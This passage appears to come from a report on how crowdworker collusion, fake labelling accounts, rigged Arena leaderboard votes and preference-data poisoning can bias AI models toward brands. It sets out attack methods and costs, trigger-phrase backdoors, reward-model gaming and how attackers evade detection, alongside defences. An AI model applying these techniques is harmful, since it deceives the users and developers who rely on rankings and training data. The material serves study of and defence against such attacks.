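Random assignment stops workers from choosing the items they want to influence. Suppose 30 workers in a pool of 1,000 collude, and the buyer sends each item to ten workers at random. Three or more colluders will land on the same item only about once in 400 items. If colluders add 40 points whenever they see an Ostrel product, the product's plain average rises by 1.2 points, compared with 12 in the earlier example. But the protection depends on the colluders' share of the pool, and specialist projects may have few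 workers. If 30 accounts in a pool of 100 colluded, an average of three in every ten ratings would again come from colluders.

A buyer can also test for collusion by looking for workers who make the same mistakes. Shared correct answers are weak evidence because honest workers share them too. In the printer example, the correlation between the three colluders' errors would be about 0.66, which is very unusual for people working separately. With the 10-point lie, the correlation would be about 0.09, and chance often produces a higher one over 20 products. The buyer would do better to collect many scores and sort each worker's errors by brand. A group that consistently overrates Ostrel would then stand out, although some of its members might just like Ostrel printers.

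*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites research on "non-adversarial" collusion, in which workers share answers without meaning to sabotage the result. Their labels are still counted as several independent opinions, even though they represent only one.

All these comparisons fail if most of the workers collude, because the honest ones then look like the deviants. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) shows that a buyer can still find items of nearly the best quality by personally judging a small number of items. This holds even when the unreliable workers are a majority, coordinate with one another and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. It requires that a known minimum share of workers agree with the buyer's judgment on average and make independent errors. The theoretical result is encouraging, and it suggests that a little trusted checking may be more useful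 than another hundred anonymous labels.

### Fraud at labelling companies

The calculations above assume that the buyer knows how many people are working. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that makes this doubtful. Its reporters posed as a Spanish resident in a messaging group that traded accounts for Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. A man calling himself Felix offered to open an account in the resident's name and hide his own location behind a Spanish home internet connection. He said he obtained ten ready-to-use false accounts a day.

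Most of these buyers seem to want better pay. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so someone in Kenya can earn far more through a European account, usually after giving its owner a share. Some sellers are swindlers, and the reporters paid one $100 for an account that never arrived. *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offered real or fake accounts, and that about 40 were removed.

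An identity check at registration establishes whose documents were used to open an account, but not who is using it a month later. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it also monitors behaviour in real time and deactivates suspicious accounts. There is some sign that this works, since one manager of a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. But a manager who kept 40 accounts could run them as sybils, and on a project with 100 workers he would control 40% of the workforce.

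Vetting of paid labellers has sometimes been loose. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc. into work that Scale AI did for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described large amounts of "spam", including gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that nobody checked whether workers had the degrees the project required, and that some people the company had caught returned by disguising their location. One former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in his team at once, which suggests that spammers were not spread randomly across teams. Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before anything reached customers.

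Another leak exposed the instructions themselves. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 documents from Scale AI's projects that anyone with the link could open, and some were editable. An outsider who changed a sentence in the guidelines could have influenced many honest workers without opening an account, though the article reports no case of this.

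By 2026, labelling companies were also dismissing people for handing the work to chatbots. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said colleagues had been fired for this. One said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it prohibits the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. The ifeng article describes a Mercor worker who had to accept a background check and monitoring software before she could start, and whose managers called the company she was working for only "the client". Keeping the client's name from workers probably makes it a little harder for an outsider to know whom to bribe.

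The internal rules that Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use automatic AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and they mustn't tell the worker what made them suspicious. These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot to individual judgment, and a wrongly accused worker would struggle to contest the accusation without knowing the reasons for it.

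Chatbot-written answers can bias the data even when workers don't mean to favour anyone. If six out of ten workers paste in answers from the same chatbot, their mistakes will tend to agree, just as colluders' mistakes do. Any bias the chatbot has towards a famous brand then enters the data as the majority opinion of the ten workers. This is ordinary favour, but neither a majority vote nor CRH would remove it.

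It is hard to say how common it is for paid workers to use chatbots to do their tasks. A study by Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research, found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating its survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But the participants had high approval ratings, so they were presumably among Prolific's most reliable. The political scientist Sean Westwood, whose own study had shown that chatbots could get into surveys, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. Workers may also be more tempted to use a chatbot for long, tedious labelling tasks than for a short survey.

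None of these reports describes a worker promoting a company. The closest case to a deliberate attack involves a contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too, and that is probably right for one person acting alone.

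## Rigged votes in a public ranking of AI models

One dishonest rater among hundreds may not matter, but an AI company that wanted a better reputation could recruit many. An obvious target would be Arena, a public site that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. It was known as Chatbot Arena or LMArena until January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose models to compare by name, but Arena leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

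Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By mid-2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, according to its own figures. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). By June, its paid evaluation service was generating revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The service's customers include AI developers, so Arena can earn money from the companies it ranks.

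A high ranking is valuable to AI companies because rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity a developer gets and who receives funding (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*).

### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a rating and links the gap between two ratings to the chance that one beats the other:

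chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means 91%. The site's software calculates the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

The gaps between top models can be tiny. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1522, according to 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By the formula, voters would prefer Carbon in 50.6% of direct comparisons. The article treats the two as tied within the margin of error, though its headline puts Carbon first.

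Suppose two rival companies had models with these ratings. Call them Kestrel (1522) and Marlin (1526), and suppose each has had 10,000 votes, all against opponents rated 1450. Kestrel has won 60.2% of its comparisons and Marlin 60.8%, a difference of 55 wins. Kestrel's maker now arranges 300 extra votes, all for Kestrel. If the other ratings stay put, Kestrel's rating becomes

1450 + 400 × log₁₀(6,322 wins / 3,978 losses) = 1530,

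and it overtakes Marlin. About 140 extra wins would have been enough to draw level. The number depends on the gap and on how many honest votes Kestrel already has:

| Kestrel's honest votes | Marlin's lead | Extra wins Kestrel needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 points | 140 |
| 10,000 | 40 points | 1,560 |
| 100,000 | 4 points | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 40 points | 15,600 |

A rating based on 10,000 votes has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a careful reader wouldn't give much weight to Kestrel's new lead, but Kestrel's maker could still announce the lead in a press release.

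### Recognising a model by its answers

Kestrel's maker can do this only if its voters know which answer is Kestrel's. Asking a model for its name often works, but the site throws out votes on answers that mention a model's name. In January 2025 two research teams described subtler methods.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's operators on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They gave 22 models the same requests, collected 50 answers from each model to each request, and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen requests, the classifier could tell a target model's answers from other models' more than 95% of the time. Models were easiest to identify from their answers to requests about maths or in languages other than English.

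In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of 25 models had answered a request that wasn't in its training data. It was right about 79% of the time, and the correct model was among its top five guesses 97% of the time. This task is harder than Huang and colleagues' test, since random guessing would score 4% here and 50% there, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean the classifier is worse.

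A company promoting its own model may not need a classifier. Huang and colleagues point out that it could log every answer its model gives and check the log for the answer on the screen.

### How many votes it takes

Both teams ran their attacks offline, adding rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones from the site. Huang and colleagues' attacker votes only when it recognises the target model and skips every other comparison. These are some of their results:

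| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Comparisons the attacker has to open |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to open so many comparisons because each model appears in only one or two of every hundred. Models with fewer votes are generally easier to move, which helps explain why the lowest-ranked model could climb four places with so little effort.

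Min and colleagues found a way to also use comparisons that don't include the target model. The software fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can change the rating of a third. If Marlin loses to another model, its rating falls, and Kestrel may overtake it. Their attacker therefore votes in every comparison, choosing whichever result helps the target most.

In one set of simulations, the target started in 92nd place. It rose to 87th with 5,000 votes of this kind, 82nd with 20,000 and 70th with 50,000. An attacker who opened the same numbers of comparisons but voted only in those that included the target raised it to 91st, 87th and 79th. In another test, 20,000 votes on other models raised the target by five or six places, even though it never appeared in the new comparisons.

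Min and colleagues write in their abstract that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking. In these simulations, the attacker at first needed closer to 1,000 votes to gain each place, and always knew which models it was looking at. When half of the comparisons stayed anonymous, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from about ten places to between four and six, which is still useful for a company in the middle of the table. The result is weaker evidence about the contest for first place, where models tend to have more votes.

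### Making the attack expensive

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker facing no protections would need to spend at most $440, nearly all of it on collecting answers to train the classifier. With protections, the cost is

(number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier.

An action is a vote or an opened comparison. The site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHA puzzles. Logins help mainly when combined with a limit on each account. If each account could open only 100 comparisons, an attacker who needed 206,000 comparisons would need 2,060 fake (sybil) accounts.

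The site could also ignore repeated requests, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier each time. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per request, at which price moving from fifth place to first would cost roughly $450,000. But this protection wouldn't hinder a company that can recognise its own model's answers from a log.

Operators can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can get around this by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model isn't being compared. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate ratings, so that anyone copying them would stand out from honest voters. This improved detection in their tests, but it would also make the public ranking less accurate.

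Min and colleagues had similar trouble with their defences. When their attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the places it had gained. They also tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite, but the attacker still gained six or seven places even with a strict version of this filter. Huang and colleagues accept that a rich attacker could hire real people and probably never be caught.

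### Promoting a model with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues describe a campaign that could raise a model's rank using only honest votes. From 100,000 public votes on 55 models, they identified the language in which each model did best against its rivals. They then added up to 10,000 more comparisons in that language, using the results that real voters had given. One model, Reka Core, rose from 33rd place to 18th when Hungarian comparisons were added. A company could achieve this by asking people to write in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer they preferred.

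As with the Ostrel owners' forum, such a campaign would be planted favour if it were organised in secret. To limit the effect, Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of requests in Hungarian would count no more than a few. An attacker could then choose a less obvious category. When the researchers sorted requests by traits such as creativity and mathematics, models still gained up to 14 places.

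They also tested adding copies of other models to the ranking. If Kestrel beats a third model unusually easily, adding ten copies of that model gives Kestrel many more easy wins than its rivals get. One model rose from 19th to 4th this way. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose slightly.

These experiments allowed the attacker to add a tenth as many votes as the dataset already held. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same attack there might take 500,000, which would be hard to hide. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the dataset and look much more vulnerable.

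### The dispute over private testing

A company can also benefit from a ranking's rules without anyone manipulating the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million comparisons and accused the site of favouring a few large developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. Developers could see how each version scored and publish only the best. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, an AI company that submits its own models to the site.

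Choosing the best of many scores inflates a model's rating even when the versions are identical, because every score is partly luck. After 3,000 votes, a rating is typically about 6 points too high or too low. The highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on the real site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

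LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from that error.

LMArena's operators had a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in quality, but reported the gain inconsistently: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also argued that helping developers find their best version is good. If voters really prefer one version, publishing it is ordinary product development, though companies that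 can test more versions still have an advantage.

Much of the dispute was therefore about access to private testing. LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena then promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy hadn't made this clear enough.

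Singh and colleagues also complained about who received the data, estimating that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. This could matter because developers can train on what the site's visitors ask. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

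Singh and colleagues largely agreed with LMArena on the share going to open models, which anyone can download. LMArena accused the researchers of putting it at 8.8% when the real figure was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights are public brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%.

The most awkward case for the site involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had entered an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the downloadable version to the site. Better checks on voters would not have helped, because no votes were faked.

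### What the site changed

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now states that all developers may test several versions of a model before release. If a developer tests more than 10 versions at once, LMArena marks the published score as "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. The site has also kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had quietly stopped appearing, compared with 47 on the official list.

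Those fresh votes reduce the luck in a score but don't necessarily remove it. If the site keeps 3,000 earlier votes in the calculation, 2,000 new ones would cut an 11-point advantage to about 7 points. Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger measures, such as publishing every private score and limiting private versions to a fixed number, perhaps three at a time. LMArena included neither in the plans it announced in its reply.

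The rules on substituting models are stricter. Arena's April 2026 policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it. It also removes a model that isn't publicly available within two weeks of its score appearing. Arena says in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* that it adjusts the calculation for how often each model appears, and that at least 20% of comparisons involve only public models.

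None of these studies documents vote fraud on the live site. The operators said in Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, and Fleisig and colleagues chose not to interfere with the live ranking. The operators' statement is only moderately reassuring, because the attacks that worked best in the simulations also tended to evade detection. It also dates from when the site was still largely a research project, and a place near the top has probably become more valuable since.

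## Preference data that rewards praise of a brand

Arena's visitors rank finished models, but developers can also train a model on people's choices between answers, often through a reward model. A dishonest voter could then change the model's answers.

### From pairs of answers to a score

The reward model reads a request together with one answer and gives it a score. Training fits these scores to the preference data with the same Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses for its ratings, so the gap between two scores gives the chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

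chance that A beats B = σ(A's score − B's score), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For each pair, the training software calculates a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit what people chose:

loss = −log σ(preferred answer's score − rejected answer's score)

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, the formula gives it an 88% chance of winning and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model in small steps to lower the average loss.

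Suppose a dataset has 100,000 honest pairs, and only 50 of them mention Ostrel printers. An attacker adds 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer praises Ostrel. The poisoned pairs are about 1% of the dataset but about 95% of the pairs that mention Ostrel. A reward model trained on this data can reduce its loss on the poisoned pairs by giving extra points for praise of Ostrel, and honest pairs about recipes or grammar do almost nothing to correct this.

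Reward models can also exaggerate patterns that nobody planted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of answers, such as wordiness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models rewarded features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

### How selection multiplies a small bias

The simplest way to train an assistant with a reward model is *best-of-N*. The assistant writes N answers per request, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the assistant on the highest-scoring answer to each request. The developer can then repeat the process with the fine-tuned assistant.

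Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers about equipping a home office name Ostrel, and the reward model scores a random answer that names Ostrel above a random one that doesn't 64% of the time. The developer uses N = 32, so an answer has to beat 31 others to enter the training data. This modest bias makes a much bigger difference to an answer's chance of coming first out of 32 than to its chance of winning a single comparison. If the scores follow a bell curve and the assistant learns to copy the winning answers exactly, the share naming Ostrel rises to about 22% after one round, 44% after two and 69% after three.

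Real assistants don't copy their training data exactly, so these figures are only illustrative. But the bias compounds, because each round starts from an assistant that already mentions Ostrel more often.

### Planting praise for Coca Cola

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this loop with real names by poisoning two public datasets that developers use for training. One was the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, about 44,000 pairs from Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant. The other was Stanford Human Preferences, which has about 349,000 pairs of Reddit comments. Its creators used Reddit votes to infer which comment people preferred.

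The six targets were Coca Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees. For each target and dataset, the researchers tried to plant praise in one experiment and criticism in another, for 24 experiments in total. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite preferred answers to include the wanted opinion. In at least half of the poisoned pairs, they ranked such an answer above one that people had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to distinguish the wanted opinion from its opposite. The poison rate was 1% for the Reddit data and 4.6% for HH-RLHF.

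The researchers then compared each rewritten answer with the original that people had preferred. This table shows how often the reward model gave the rewritten answer the higher score, averaged over the six targets:

| Dataset and planted opinion | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Reddit, praise | 62.1% | 91.2% |
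| Reddit, criticism | 67.4% | 88.5% |

On the Reddit data, the clean reward model already favoured the rewritten answers, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote more smoothly than the average Reddit user. The poison therefore added only 21 to 29 percentage points, compared with about 65 on HH-RLHF.

The clean and poisoned reward models both agreed with people on about 72% of ordinary pairs, so a developer who checked only the usual accuracy figure would not have noticed the poisoning.

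The poison also changed what the assistants wrote. The researchers used best-of-N with 32 answers per request and repeated it three times. These are some of the results, as the share of answers that contained the planted opinion:

| Target and opinion | Dataset | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca Cola, praise | HH-RLHF | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
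| Shell, praise | Reddit | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Shell, criticism | HH-RLHF | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Coca Cola, praise | Reddit | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Pfizer, criticism | HH-RLHF | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share kept growing and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, including 11 of the 12 that planted praise and 7 of the 12 that planted criticism. One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N can only select from what the assistant writes. After fine-tuning on HH-RLHF, the assistants wrote the planted praise in 3% to 14% of answers but the planted criticism in less than 3%.

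An attacker who wants praise also has to train the reward model to distinguish praise from criticism. When the researchers left out the pairs that contrasted the two, the reward model learned to reward any mention of the target's name. On HH-RLHF, it almost always scored an answer that attacked the target above a good answer that didn't mention the target.

The poisoned data also led reward models to favour praise of competitors, though less strongly. The researchers replaced Coca Cola with Pepsi in answers that praised Coca Cola. The reward model trained on the poisoned HH-RLHF data scored the Pepsi version above the original answer 86% of the time, compared with 97% for the Coca Cola version. Across all targets, such swaps reduced the figure by 24 points on HH-RLHF and 14 on the Reddit data. A company that poisoned a dataset might therefore also promote its rivals, but only if the assistant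 wrote about them.

These attacks were effective but not subtle. In one poisoned example, a person asks how to cut down on caffeine, and the rewritten reply asks whether they would rather join Antifa. An assistant that praised Coca Cola in 99.9% of its answers would be ridiculed within hours of its release. The researchers accept that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest limiting it to certain requests, but they didn't test this. They also argue that the poison is hard to detect because the rewritten answers closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. Automatic similarity measures may miss it, but a person who read the caffeine reply would surely notice.

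The experiment used only FLAN-T5 models, the larger with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and only best-of-N training. The researchers expected other models and methods to be vulnerable too. Using a smaller reward model did not reliably prevent poisoning. The smaller model was about as easy to poison with praise as the larger one, though on HH-RLHF it responded much less to planted criticism.

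### Tesla, Starbucks and a trigger phrase

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, extended the tests to 22 models. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the same loss, but calculates an answer's score from the assistant itself:

score = β × log (answer's probability now / its probability before this training)

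The constant β controls how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour.

Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs with answers that mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They also added the phrase "What do you think?" to the request in each poisoned pair. This made the attack a backdoor. Without the phrase, most models mentioned the target about as often as their clean versions did. With it, the results varied enormously:

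| Model | Extra answers mentioning Tesla | Extra answers mentioning Starbucks |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 points | 94.9 points |
| Llama-3-8b | 5.6 points | 14.3 points |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 points | 72.1 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 points | 97.5 points |

Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase across the four targets was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion one. The choice of phrase mattered as much. Switching to a phrase that fitted the conversation less naturally raised the increase in Tesla mentions from Llama-3-8b from 6 points to 94. A seller can't conclude much from a result on one model with one phrase, and neither can a developer who finds that an attack failed.

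Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the poison rate, and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large effect. Their formula doesn't support this very well. For Qwen-1.5-14b, it implies that about 0.06% of answers mention Tesla without poison and that each percentage point of poison multiplies that share by nearly five, so 1% poison would raise it only to about 0.3%. The formula also fits poorly at higher rates. At a 3% poison rate, it predicts mentions in about 6% of answers, but the main test found an increase of 65 percentage points.

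The researchers also compared DPO with four similar training methods, using attacks that made answers less helpful or less harmless instead of promoting a brand. The average damage ranged from 23 to 30 points. One method was designed to cope with wrong labels but did hardly better than DPO, perhaps because random errors partly cancel out, while an attacker's false labels all push in the same direction.

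### Newer models and quieter aims

Later tests have found that newer models are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. Because the subject was the trigger, an ordinary user could set off the attack without typing an unusual phrase, much as a question about printers might set off a preference for Ostrel. The attack increased the negative answers in both models tested, but the models learned to rank the poisoned answers above the alternatives more reliably than they learned to write such answers.

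*DPOison-VL* (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, which handles images as well as text. With 8% of the data poisoned, the attack remained effective in training runs of up to five passes through the data. This is unsurprising, since each pass repeats the poisoned pairs along with the honest ones.

An attacker can also disadvantage a group by making a model refuse to help it. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), poisoning 1% of the data made a medical chatbot refuse health questions from a chosen racial group, creating a gap of 23 percentage points between groups. A hiring tool that refused to summarise CVs from one university created a gap of 27 points in selection. Developers could mistake these refusals for the excessive caution they already expect from safety training. A company could presumably use the same approach to stop a model discussing a rival's products.

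All these attackers could supply new answers or rewrite old ones. A paid worker may only be able to choose between two existing answers, the case that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses. In the Ostrel example, such a worker could influence at most the 50 honest pairs that mention the brand. That is very few, but no other evidence about Ostrel would contradict them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels. It also cites a mathematical result that an attacker who adds new pairs may need many of them, so the small poison rates that worked in these experiments may not be enough everywhere.

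### One user's thumbs

A user who rates a chatbot's answers can't write those answers directly. Hillel and colleagues got around this by asking questions that made the model choose between a true answer and a false one. The attacker voted for the false answer whenever it appeared. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used KTO, a method that learns from up or down votes on single answers and doesn't need pairs of answers.

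One set of votes supported the claim that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attacker's requests had also included the question "What is a Wag?" The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned votes to 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% with no poison. The researchers suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push in one direction, while honest votes about other subjects do little to counteract them. The poisoned pairs about Ostrel work in the same way. But a popular chatbot collects far more than 10,000 honest votes, and the finding may not hold with millions.

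The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. At the usual amounts of poison, it gave its original answers about the wag and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claim. With DPO, the false claim about the wag appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of written answers. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO and KTO results comparable, which seems to overstate the similarity, since they found 51% to 65% with KTO.

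Insecure code was an exception. After the attack, 60% of the programs the model wrote contained a security flaw that the attacker had voted for. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, brands may be a fairly easy target, because if a model can already name six printer makers, the attack only has to change how often it picks each one.

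A developer could limit how many votes each account contributes and discard votes on conversations in which the user supplied the answer. These checks would stop the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested. They would be less useful against someone who used many fake accounts to ask ordinary questions about printers and give a thumbs-up to any answer that recommended Ostrel, because each vote would look like one from a satisfied customer.

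OpenAI combines such votes with other reward signals, which should dilute an attack. But it believes the combined changes in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. A vote's influence therefore depends on a weighting that voters can't see and that the developer may get wrong.

### Keeping the data sources apart

Developers often use preference data twice, fine-tuning the assistant on the preferred answers and training the reward model on the pairs. In *Best-of-Venom*, the poisoned data therefore trained the assistant to mention the target and the reward model to reward those mentions. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using different sources for the two steps, or at least a trusted source for the reward model's data.

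The researchers tested the idea by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned assistants' answers. After fine-tuning and after the first round of best-of-N, it selected few answers that mentioned the target. It selected many such answers only when most of those available mentioned the target. This is good evidence that a clean reward model can block the early growth, but the researchers didn't retrain the assistants on its choices.

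The defence may also be weaker for a brand that an assistant already mentions. Attacks in *Best-of-Venom* always succeeded when the fine-tuned assistant expressed the planted opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers. The researchers infer that for very common names, poisoning the reward model alone would be enough. Few brands appear in 5% of all conversations, but any well-known printer maker probably appears in more than 5% of answers about which printer to buy. An attacker who cared only about those answers might not need to poison the fine-tuning data.

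Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested poisoning of the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data on newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They planted a backdoor that removed safety behaviour, so their results bear only indirectly on brands. They trained some of the assistants with PPO, a method that makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalising large departures from the assistant's starting behaviour. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data failed because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning only the reward model's data also failed, even when 5% of it was poisoned. Poisoning both largely succeeded on the larger models but not on the smallest.

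With DPO, separation gave much less protection. On the smallest model, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs was enough for the attack to succeed completely, even when the fine-tuning data was clean. Splitting a smaller amount of poison between the two datasets worked equally well.

Separate sources are therefore most useful to a developer who trains a separate reward model and knows where both datasets came from, since two datasets with different names may still draw on the same Reddit threads. Sanderson and colleagues also warn that testing each step alone can mislead, because a weak attack in one dataset may become effective when combined with poison in another.

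### When an AI does the judging

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to compare answers, because it is cheaper and faster. Dishonest workers can then no longer skew the labels, but the developer also loses the protection of having many judges. A worker who labels one pair in a thousand can bias only that small share, while a biased model affects every pair. The developer also can't look for a suspicious group that disagrees with the majority, because one model makes all the judgments.

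This bias can arise without anyone planting it. A model with the preference for real brands that Chu and Hou found might well reward famous names if it were used to judge training answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, differed systematically in the values they favoured. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data, so a developer with honest labels can still end up with a biased reward model because of the language model it started with.

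*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a model in the same family. This bias arises without deliberate poisoning, but it could give an AI company an advantage whenever others use its model as a judge.

Someone can also poison a judge deliberately. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave to an attacker's model, whose outputs contained a one-token trigger. *Model merging*, which combines several trained models into one, reduced the attack's success to nearly zero without making the judge worse. Merging would presumably do less against a preference for famous brands that all the merged models shared.

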